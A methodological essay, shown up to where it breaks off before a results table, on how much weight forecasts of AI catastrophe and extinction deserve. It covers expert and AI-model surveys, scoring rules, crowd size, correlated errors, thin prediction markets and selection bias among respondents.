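# How much weight to give forecasts of AI catastrophe that few people make and no outcome can check

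## What these forecasts are and how forecasts are normally checked

A forecast of AI catastrophe is someone's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by some date. People in the AI industry often call it p(doom). Some of these numbers come from a single researcher or executive speaking in public. Others come from organisations that ask many people the same question and publish an aggregate of the answers, usually the median. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and the published figures vary widely.

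The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers that a panel of AI experts gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel is part of a three-year survey that also questions the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in short-range tournaments). The institute presented the survey in *Introducing LEAP*. On 10 September it put a similar question to four leading AI models. It published their median beside the experts' in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. On 9 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted a figure on X. Maxwell (2026) reproduced the post in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

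| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (median) | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models (median) | 10 September 2026 | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
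| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Human extinction, in the institute's paraphrase | "Next few decades" | 25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% | Maxwell |

### What the numbers count

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The expert panel shows this most clearly, because the people and the deadline stay the same and only the event changes. The median expert gave a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute found, the median expert gave a 62% chance, about thirty times higher, to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

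The threshold for "catastrophic" can be almost as low. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. More than a million deaths would count, but so would a financial loss above $100 billion or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. That 10% is therefore not directly comparable with Hubinger's, which refers to human extinction.

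Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, and accounting for them makes the gap between Hubinger and the median expert larger. Barring a very slow decline, anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity within five years, so by any given date extinction cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe at the 10% bar. Hubinger's figure therefore implies a more than 10% chance of such a catastrophe by about 2036. That is at least five times the 2% chance the median expert gave the same event by 2050, even though the expert's forecast allows fourteen more years for it to happen.

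Loss of control is harder to place on this scale. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People could permanently lose control of AI systems and mostly survive, or they could die in huge numbers from a weapon that someone built with an AI that followed its instructions. A person can therefore consistently think loss of control is likely and extinction is unlikely, so it is inaccurate for a headline to treat the two as the same forecast.

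### The argument of September 2026

Hubinger was replying to his colleague Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed, gave his number, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (getting an AI far more capable than people to act on human goals). Others then spoke out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine current and former laboratory staff, and noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had called 10% a reasonable estimate for extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development terrifying but wrote that he did not know his probabilities "on literal extinction".

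Writers who repeated Hubinger's forecast changed it, and each change made it a different forecast. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and the article's opening added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then changed the deadline from a decade to 2030.

Shendruk objected mainly to the number itself, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, pooling many such hunches doesn't help, because the median of baseless numbers is also baseless. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that a stated probability leads the public to assume, wrongly, that it comes from an expert with a track record at this kind of prediction and that data or a model supports it. Gold accepted that technical people can usefully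 put probabilities on uncertain beliefs to compare them and revise them on new evidence, but objected to announcing those probabilities as if they were measurements. Some security specialists preferred not to forecast at all. Hall interviewed one of them, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg would not predict the future and treated the year's AI break-ins as security incidents that better practice could reduce.

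The dispute was still going in November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has attached no dates to the estimate.

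The critics are right that no series of past cases stands behind any of these figures, though that alone doesn't disqualify them. Forecasters regularly put probabilities on one-off events, such as whether a government will fall or an army will cross a border, and some do it much better than others. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, lists a shortage of data among the situations where forecasting is most useful. Readers have grounds to trust such forecasts because somebody checks them afterwards, so Gold's point about track records is the stronger half of the complaint.

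### How an ordinary forecast earns trust

The check has four steps: a clear question, a resolution, a score and a record.

A question is clear if readers could agree, before and after the date, on what would count as a yes. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. Its example of a good one asks what score the country will get in a named annual report on freedom in 2050. Alexander's estimate, if Pinker describes it correctly, fails this test because it has no deadline, so there is no day on which it could turn out wrong.

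Resolution is the official ruling on how a question turned out. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, and sometimes they cannot rule either way. They ruled a question on whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022 "ambiguous" because the available reports did not settle it. If the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions turned out to be false, they annul the question. Nobody gets a score on an ambiguous or annulled question.

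The score compares the stated probability with the outcome. One score means little, because a person who gives 10% to an event that then happens may have been wrong or unlucky. Scores from many questions form a record, which also shows calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen.

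Surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms all produce forecasts, but they apply these steps to different degrees. Surveys only collect answers, and many collect opinions, which have no right answer to check. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Other surveys, like the expert panel's, collect probabilities. A tournament gives a group of forecasters a list of questions to answer over a fixed period, usually with prizes. The best-known one on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, in which, according to Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus stays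 open all year, lets anyone answer, and publishes a running median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

In a prediction market, traders use real or virtual money to buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose a contract that pays $1 trades at 7 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 15% likely expects to gain 8 cents on each contract and so buys, which pushes the price up. Observers therefore read the price as the traders' joint probability, here 7%. Traders have this incentive to correct the price only if they expect to collect when they are right.

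### Scores that reward true belief

The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing test of accuracy. A forecaster would match the superforecasters' score by giving 69% to the correct answer on every question, and the public's by giving 65%.

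The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The same 80% forecast of rain scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. A rule that penalizes the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it, looks reasonable but lacks this property. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 30% likely and reports q has an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0. Everyone who thinks a catastrophe is less likely than not would therefore minimize their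 expected penalty by reporting zero.

Squaring removes the problem. If the true belief is p and the report is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. If the forecaster believes the probability is 30%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and a report of 10% has an expected score of 0.25.

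By the same formula, the incentive is weak when probabilities are small, as they are in most forecasts of AI catastrophe. Reporting 1% when one believes 10% adds an expected penalty of 0.0081. Reporting 0.1% when one believes 1% is a proportionally equal error, but the penalty is 0.000081, a hundred times smaller. Under the logarithmic score the penalty falls only about tenfold, so that rule suits rare events better. With either rule, a track record still takes a long time to become informative. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated events, there is still a 37% chance that none occurs, and a rival who said 0.1% throughout will then have the better score.

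### Where the check breaks

Many forecasts of AI catastrophe have three further weaknesses, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Few people make the forecasts, the forecasts depend on a condition that may not be met, and people who forecast a catastrophe cannot be rewarded if they are right.

Forecasts that rest on few forecasters, little money or little effort are thin forecasts. Even a clear question that an administrator can resolve may get only a thin forecast. Suppose nine people on a platform estimate the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2031, and they give the invented figures of 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80%. The median is 20%, but it would be 30% if the two lowest forecasters had not answered. All nine will get a score, but the platform's reputation is poor evidence about a median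 that two absences could raise by half. A platform earns its reputation with the medians of crowds, in which, according to Metaculus's account of the theory, individual biases largely balance out unless the whole group leans the same way. The AI-generated figures in the table are also thin, because they come from only four models, whose answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

A forecast that depends on a condition can't be resolved if the condition fails, however many people make it. The institute asked its panel how much cybercrime loss the FBI would report for 2031 if AI progress by 2030 turned out rapid, and how much if it turned out slow. The median expert answered $70 billion for rapid progress and $46 billion for slow. The FBI will presumably publish a figure, but at most one of the two scenarios will have happened, so at least one of the answers can't be checked. Metaculus annuls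 a conditional question if its condition fails.

The problem that a yes outcome can't be scored is most serious for questions about extinction, meaning the death of all, or nearly all, humans. In the 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters estimated the unconditional probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. If it doesn't, somebody can in principle score their forecasts, although many of the forecasters will be dead by then. If it does, nobody will be left to give or receive a score. The only penalty that can be applied under the Brier rule is therefore q², where q is the forecast probability, and forecasters minimize it by answering zero whatever they believe. Metaculus annuls questions with the opposite defect, those that could realistically resolve only as yes, because shrewd users would learn to forecast too high on them. The problem is milder for an AI catastrophe at the 10% threshold,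 since most people could survive to score the forecasts, if the institutions that keep the records survived as well.

One question can have all of these faults. Suppose twelve people on a platform answer this question: if an AI system matches the best human researchers by the end of 2028, will AI kill all humans by 2040? If no such system exists by the deadline, the administrators annul the question. If one does and humanity survives, whoever wrote 0% gets the best score. If one does and AI kills all humans, nobody gets a score. A forecaster who believed the probability was 20%, and said so, does not score better than one who wrote 0% in any of these cases.

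## How many forecasters are enough

When only a few people have made a forecast, asking more people reduces the errors that forecasters make separately, but not the errors they share.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each forecaster's answer is the probability that the evidence really supports, plus an error. Over many questions the errors average zero and have variance s² (their average squared size), and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. At r = 0, one person's error is no guide to another's. At r = 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the sum of n errors contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of forecasters. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

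[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the (1 − r)/n part shrinks as the crowd grows. With r = 0.3, ten forecasters leave 0.3 + 0.7/10, or 37%, of a single forecaster's error variance. A hundred leave 31%, and no crowd gets below 30%. Survey statisticians express the same limit as an effective number of independent estimators, an idea that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish (1965). That number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At r = 0.3, ten forecasters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and either a hundred or a million are equivalent to about 3.3.

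On a single question, any error that forecasters share shifts all their answers in the same direction, so it doesn't show up in the spread of the answers. Forty forecasters who all rely on the same mistaken paper will agree closely, and their median will look reliable.

Once questions have resolved, researchers can estimate how much error forecasters share. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses the errors of 6,608 of them on 497 questions. Trios from the most accurate tenth of forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess arises because some questions are hard for everybody. After allowing for difficulty and individual accuracy, pairs from the same team,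 who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training shared no extra error. People may not have joined teams at random, so the team effect is only an association, but it suggests that shared information matters more than shared method. This is a problem for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the people who make them read much of the same writing and can look up each other's published numbers.

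AI forecasters share errors too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 papers that found correlated errors across different language models, with higher correlations among the more capable ones. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tests pools of two to five models in 16 comparison groups. At least one two-model pool matched or beat the benchmark in 11 groups, and the count was 12 with three models and 11 with four or five. The four AI models that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in September should therefore count as fewer than four opinions. Human forecasters could also come to share errors, because many people now privately consult the same AI source before they forecast, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out.

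Nobody can measure r for AI catastrophe itself, since that would require a set of resolved catastrophe questions. If r were 0.6 instead of 0.3, a hundred forecasters would be only as informative as 1.7 independent ones.

### The record on Metaculus

Metaculus has enough resolved questions to test how much the number of forecasters affects accuracy. One comparison covers 626 yes-or-no questions that ran for less than a year. It relates the Brier score of the community median a quarter of the way through each question, before late news reveals the answer, to the number of people who had forecast by then. Each doubling of that number went with a score 0.012 lower (lower is better), but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, includes zero. At face value, going from 8 forecasters to 128 improves the score by 0.048, about as much as going from well-calibrated forecasts of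 73% to ones of 82%.

| Forecasters | Questions | Mean Brier score | Questions with a median of 10–90% | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | 11 | 0.196 | 10 | 0.216 |
| 8–11 | 14 | 0.196 | 10 | 0.238 |
| 12–15 | 19 | 0.180 | 18 | 0.189 |
| 16–22 | 64 | 0.198 | 62 | 0.204 |
| 23–31 | 109 | 0.174 | 98 | 0.184 |
| 32–45 | 173 | 0.170 | 127 | 0.178 |
| 46–63 | 177 | 0.168 | 116 | 0.174 |
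| 64–90 | 144 | 0.172 | 60 | 0.226 |
| 91–127 | 83 | 0.133 | 34 | 0.148 |
| 128–181 | 31 | 0.150 | 18 | 0.152 |

The rows add up to 825 questions, more than the 626 used to estimate the slope. Only 25 of the 825 had fewer than twelve forecasters, so the table gives little evidence about very small crowds. It also doesn't separate the effect of crowd size from differences between popular and obscure questions. Popular questions may be easier, and the few people who answer obscure ones may be the site's most devoted and skilful users.

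Following the same question as people join avoids part of that problem. On 163 questions that ended up with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.232 with four, 0.197 with eight, 0.193 with sixteen and 0.179 with thirty-two. On 30 questions that drew more than 90, it improved from 0.198 with eight to 0.173 with ninety, though it rose and fell in between. Most of the gain came early, although some of it must be due to news that arrived while the crowd was growing. The median still moved by another 7.4 percentage points on average between the sixteenth forecaster and the thirty-second.

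For each question with at least 150 early forecasters, a later analysis drew thousands of random groups of 5, 10, 20 and so on, and scored the community forecast each group would have produced. Accuracy improved roughly logarithmically with group size, so doubling a crowd of 100 helped almost as much, proportionally, as doubling a crowd of 10. The scores also varied less between random groups as group size rose to about 30 forecasters, after which the variation changed little.

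Averaging alone shouldn't produce logarithmic gains, in which each doubling of the group helps equally. Whatever the value of r, the formula implies that going from 100 forecasters to 200 removes only a tenth as much variance as going from 10 to 20. The most likely explanation is that a small random group often misses the newest forecasts, while a large group nearly always includes some. Newer forecasts tend to be better informed, and Metaculus gives them extra weight. The resampling therefore probably overstates the benefit of adding people. A separate analysis of Metaculus tournament questions, which attract significantly more forecasters than its other questions, found no such relation between participation and accuracy.

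For an ordinary question that will resolve within a year, ten forecasters look clearly better than two or three, and thirty give a fairly dependable result. There is little reason to use hundreds unless the extra forecasters have information that the first thirty lacked.

### Fewer but better forecasters

An organiser can also try to improve the crowd instead of enlarging it. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared the two approaches on 136 questions from the last season of the Good Judgment Project. The elite crowd consisted of superforecasters, whom the project had picked from the top 2% of each earlier season. In team-based polls, 139 of them scored 0.156 and 430 ordinary forecasters scored 0.203. In prediction markets, 122 of them scored 0.173 and 404 ordinary traders scored 0.215. (These Brier scores count the squared error on both yes and no,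 so they run from 0 to 2 and come out twice as large as the Metaculus ones.)

Atanasov and colleagues then tested smaller groups of superforecasters. A simple average of all ten teams' forecasts scored 0.166. With only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, the score worsened to 0.176, still far better than the 0.228 for a simple average of more than 300 ordinary forecasters. The comparison doesn't isolate skill, because the project also put superforecasters in teams with each other and invited them to workshops.

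Picking out the best forecasters helped much less on Metaculus, where nobody organised them into teams. The five people with the best prior reputations on each question did worse as a group than everyone else combined. The best thirty beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but they never clearly beat the whole community, which included them. Even dropping the forecasters with the worst reputations made the community forecast slightly less accurate. Metaculus's own formula did better than any of these methods in most comparisons. It includes everybody's forecasts, gives more weight to people with good records, and pushes the result towards 0 or 1.

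If selection halves the error variance and leaves r at 0.3, then by the averaging formula, the average of 25 selected forecasters has 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7/25), or 16%, of an ordinary forecaster's error variance. The average of an ordinary crowd would have at least 30%, however large the crowd. But if the selected people also think more alike, their advantage shrinks, and it disappears once their r reaches about 0.6.

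Selecting forecasters also requires a record of their accuracy. The Good Judgment Project had thousands of forecasters and hundreds of resolved questions, half of which lasted 82 days or less. Nobody has such a record on AI catastrophes, so an organiser has to choose people for their accuracy on other subjects and hope that it carries over.

### Why small probabilities need bigger crowds

Most of this evidence doesn't cover questions about catastrophe. The Metaculus comparison left out questions that ran for more than a year, because the site's forecasts on them were poorly calibrated, and much of the analysis also left out questions with median forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Both rules would exclude the AI experts' catastrophe questions, which run for more than a year and had medians no higher than 5%.

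The Brier score would hide most of the trouble anyway, because it barely separates small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, the scores for forecasts of 2% and 0.2% differ by only about 0.0004. Each doubling of a Metaculus crowd seemed to improve the score by 0.012, about thirty times as much, so a tenfold disagreement about the risk would be too small to notice in the table above.

Answers about small risks also tend to spread over several powers of ten, so one person's answer can change the aggregate a lot. Consider twelve invented forecasts of an AI catastrophe: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. Their mean is 6.0% and their median is 1.5%.

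| Thirteenth forecast (invented) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.001% | 5.5% | 1% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 2% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 2% |

A single very worried person doubles the mean, while a single very confident optimist barely dents it. Before the thirteenth person arrives, the three highest forecasts already supply 83% of the mean, so an average that nominally rests on twelve people rests mostly on three. The median moves by a third in either direction, and it makes no difference to the median whether the newcomer writes 30% or 90%. (Which of the two to use is a separate question, about how to combine such numbers.)

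The median is less stable than it looks here. If the twelve are a random draw from a large population of forecasters, a 96% confidence interval for that population's median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, or from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold range. Bringing the standard error of the mean down to half a percentage point would take about 370 independent answers with this spread. Thirty people may be enough for a question about next month's election, while a catastrophe forecast from thirty people may still depend heavily on who took part.

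Several hundred forecasters would make the number repeatable, meaning that another sample from the same population would give much the same answer, but it could still be far from the truth. The 2022 tournament had 169 forecasters on its question about extinction from AI. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is r = 0.3, averaging that many forecasts leaves 30.4% of a single forecaster's error variance, and averaging ten times as many would leave 30.04%. Recruiting more people of the same kind won't settle the remaining doubts, which concern the errors participants share and how they came to take part.

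### Thin markets

In a prediction market, the number of participants matters less directly, because one well-informed trader with enough money can correct a price that a thousand others got wrong. A badly informed trader can distort the price in the same way. On most exchanges, people post offers to buy or sell a number of contracts at a set price. Anyone can push the price up by buying all the contracts offered for sale below their target price, which costs very little if few people have posted offers.

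*PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity* gives an example from Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange. Alexander had cited a market there to his many readers, and its price implied a 90% chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion. By the post's estimate, a trader could have lowered that to 75% with $59, or with about $370 after allowing for orders on the other side of the market.

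As a commenter on the post objected, moving a price is much cheaper than keeping it there. About $500 would briefly raise the price of a contract on colonising Mars by 2050 to 85%, but the commenter guessed that holding it there for more than a few hours would cost millions. Alexander once tried something similar, with permission, on Manifold, where people trade play money. He used the equivalent of $2 to push a market from 4% to 95%, and other traders pushed it back within 40 minutes.

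Smaller pushes to a market's price last longer. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets on Manifold in an experiment with 817 markets. They raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, lowered it by five in others and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank from ten points to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty. Each push cost at most $2 or so, because the experiment excluded markets that were more expensive to move. Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the push in a week, compared with 17% for the others, though that difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus undid 47%, perhaps because traders had another estimate to compare with the price.

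Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their pushes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. On a catastrophe question, a five-point push could move the price from 2% to 7%. Both numbers are well within the range of published opinion, so other traders would have no obvious reason to reverse the change. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would resolve after 2025, and remarked that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

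Market design can help. In a market with an automated market maker, a program always offers to trade, at a price that depends on how many contracts people have bought. Under the common logarithmic version, the price of a yes contract that pays $1 is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(z/b)),

where y and z are the numbers of yes and no contracts bought so far, and b determines how much money it takes to move the price. When Atanasov and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary exchange on 147 questions, it scored 0.211 against 0.245, and the ordinary exchange did its worst, relative to the other, on questions with fewer than 100 traders.

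An automated market maker still leaves low prices easy to inflate. Under the logarithmic rule, raising a price from p to q costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where b sets the market's liquidity. Going from 50% to 55% costs 0.105b. A trader can raise the apparent risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 7%, more than tripling it, for about half that amount (0.052b).

### Does more money make prices more accurate?

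Studies of real markets disagree about whether more trading makes forecasts more accurate, partly because they measure trading at different times. Polymarket's own figures, quoted in a comment under *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity*, show the Brier score (lower is better) falling from 0.09 in markets with up to $10,000 of trading to 0.02 in those with over $1 million. But a market can attract much of its money late, when the answer is nearly known. In *Trading Volume and Forecast Accuracy in Kalshi Prediction Markets*, an undergraduate thesis about Polymarket's US-regulated rival, Smole (2026) found that among markets with the same time left to run, those that had already seen more trading were more accurate. Markets that ended up with more trading in total were less accurate, possibly because uncertain and contested questions draw more bets.

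Even the largest prediction markets vary in depth. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) could score 679 of the 1,000 Polymarket markets with the most money. They ranked these by money, trades and number of traders. A week before resolution, the price was within 25 points of the outcome in 89% of the 171 busiest markets and 71% of the other 508. Trading in the less busy markets was as concentrated as if between 10 and 23 traders of equal size had done all of it, compared with more than 70 in the busiest. Even these less busy markets are among the deepest of the hundreds of thousands on Polymarket, most of which are thinly traded.

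Other results suggest that size matters much less. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The share that predicted the outcome better than chance was 93% on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, even though Polymarket was by far the largest of the three at the time. The platforms may have listed questions of different difficulty, but prices diverged even for identical contracts. In a regression on 1,019 Polymarket markets, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds no significant relation between the number of trades and the Brier score. Markets with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, normally a sign of thin trading, had smaller errors. The paper's explanation is that high trading costs keep casual bettors out and leave specialists to set the price.

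*Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an analysis of nearly 150 inflation events on Kalshi, fits that explanation. The number of contracts traded ranged from 7 to more than 11 million, yet it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. The post suggests that perhaps five or ten traders with elaborate models kept the forecasts good in quiet months. Similarly, The Jerusalem Post reported that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

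A thin market can therefore be accurate if its few traders know the subject and have enough incentive to trade. Inflation specialists can test their models against official figures every month, and they collect their winnings soon afterwards. Traders in an AI catastrophe contract would have no comparable data and would have to tie up their money for years. The growth of the exchanges does little to help with such questions, since roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sport, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

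Smole found that low-volume markets were substantially more miscalibrated far from their closing date than near it. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) studied 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the median Kalshi market had only 47 trades. Le also found that prices more than a month before closing were too close to 50%, which means they were too high for unlikely events. However, Le's calibration estimates exclude prices below 5 cents, so they don't directly apply to a catastrophe contract trading at the median expert's 2%.

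## Who chooses to answer

A forecast of AI catastrophe can be too high or too low if the people who answer hold different beliefs from those who don't. Statisticians call this a selection effect, and recruiting more forecasters doesn't correct it.

### How selection shifts an average

Suppose an organiser wants to know what a whole population of experts believes on average. Each expert gives an AI catastrophe some probability x and has some chance a of answering. Write E[ ] for an average over the whole population, including the people who never reply. In a large population, the average among those who answer is close to E[ax]/E[a]. Subtracting the true average, E[x], leaves the bias:

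E[ax]/E[a] − E[x] = (E[ax] − E[a]E[x]) / E[a] = Cov(a, x) / E[a].

The bias in the mean therefore equals the covariance between answering and belief (a measure of how much the two rise and fall together), divided by the average response rate. If worried people are more likely to answer, the covariance is positive and the mean is too high, and the reverse holds if they are less likely to answer. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so writing to ten times as many experts wouldn't change the bias.

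Suppose that 100 of 1,000 experts believe the probability is 20% and the other 900 believe it is 1%. Their true mean is 2.9%. If half of the worried experts and a tenth of the rest reply, the organiser gets 50 answers of 20% and 90 answers of 1%, with a mean of 7.8%. The formula gives the same result, since dividing the covariance of 0.684 percentage points by the response rate of 0.14 gives a bias of 4.9 points. The median stays at 1%, and would rise to 20% only if the worried experts were more than nine times as likely to reply as the others.

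The median is so steady here because there are only two opinions. The twelve invented forecasts used earlier ranged from 0.01% to 30%, with a median of 1.5%. If the six people with the highest forecasts were each twice as likely to answer as the other six, the median of the expected mix of answers would rise to 3%.

A low response rate causes no bias on its own. If 5% of the experts reply regardless of what they believe, the covariance between their forecasts and their likelihood of replying is zero. But a given gap in response rates between the worried and the rest biases the mean more when few people reply. With the same 1,000 experts, response rates of 90% for the worried and 80% for the rest give a mean of 3.1%, while rates of 15% and 5% give 5.8%. An organiser who knew the rates could correct the mean by giving more weight to the group that replied less. But nobody knows the beliefs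 of people who didn't reply, so organisers have to compare them with those who did on things they can look up, such as country or employer.

People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give much higher forecasts than AI researchers do. In a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the question before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The altered wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but the audience's interest in the subject probably explains much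 of it.

### From choosing a career to finishing the questionnaire

Selection begins when people choose a career. People who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to work on AI safety, and those who think it is overrated have little reason to work on AI at all. Both choices raise the average estimate among experts. But people who find AI alarming may also refuse to help build it, and its builders tend to be enthusiastic about it. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. Researchers may know more about the benefits, but if enthusiasm drew them into the field, it probably lowers their estimates of the risk.

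The organiser then decides whom to invite. Someone looking for experts on catastrophe will mostly find people who have written about it, which pushes the estimate up. Inviting people who publish research papers avoids that problem but misses company staff who don't publish. Some statements from laboratory employees in September 2026 suggest that those staff are more worried than academics. If they are, inviting only people who publish gives an estimate that is too low.

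Some people decline a survey because of what they believe about its subject. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey about when machines would match human abilities. One conference speaker refused to take part, calling it "such a biased questionnaire". Fearing that other sceptics had also declined, they picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and all three expected such machines sooner than the average for their group. This is some evidence against their concern, but the other 25 still didn't answer.

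On forecasting platforms and markets, people also choose their questions. This may raise the aggregate forecast if people who think extinction from AI is absurd skip the question, or lower it if people who think extinction is likely see no point in betting on it. Surveys can largely remove this choice by assigning questions at random, as Grace and colleagues did.

Finally, some people drop out partway through. The remaining answers will be too high if people leave because they find the questions silly, and too low if worried people leave because they find the discussion uninformed. A fifteen-minute questionnaire loses few people this way, but a tournament that lasts months can lose many.

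### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good near-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. That June, the Forecasting Research Institute opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Unlike an ordinary tournament, it rewarded forecasters for predicting other participants' answers to questions about years after 2030, gave prizes for well-argued explanations, and paid people for persuading others.

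Over the four stages, the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other global risks made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, whose members wrote out and disputed each other's reasons. An AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar and the institute give these medians:

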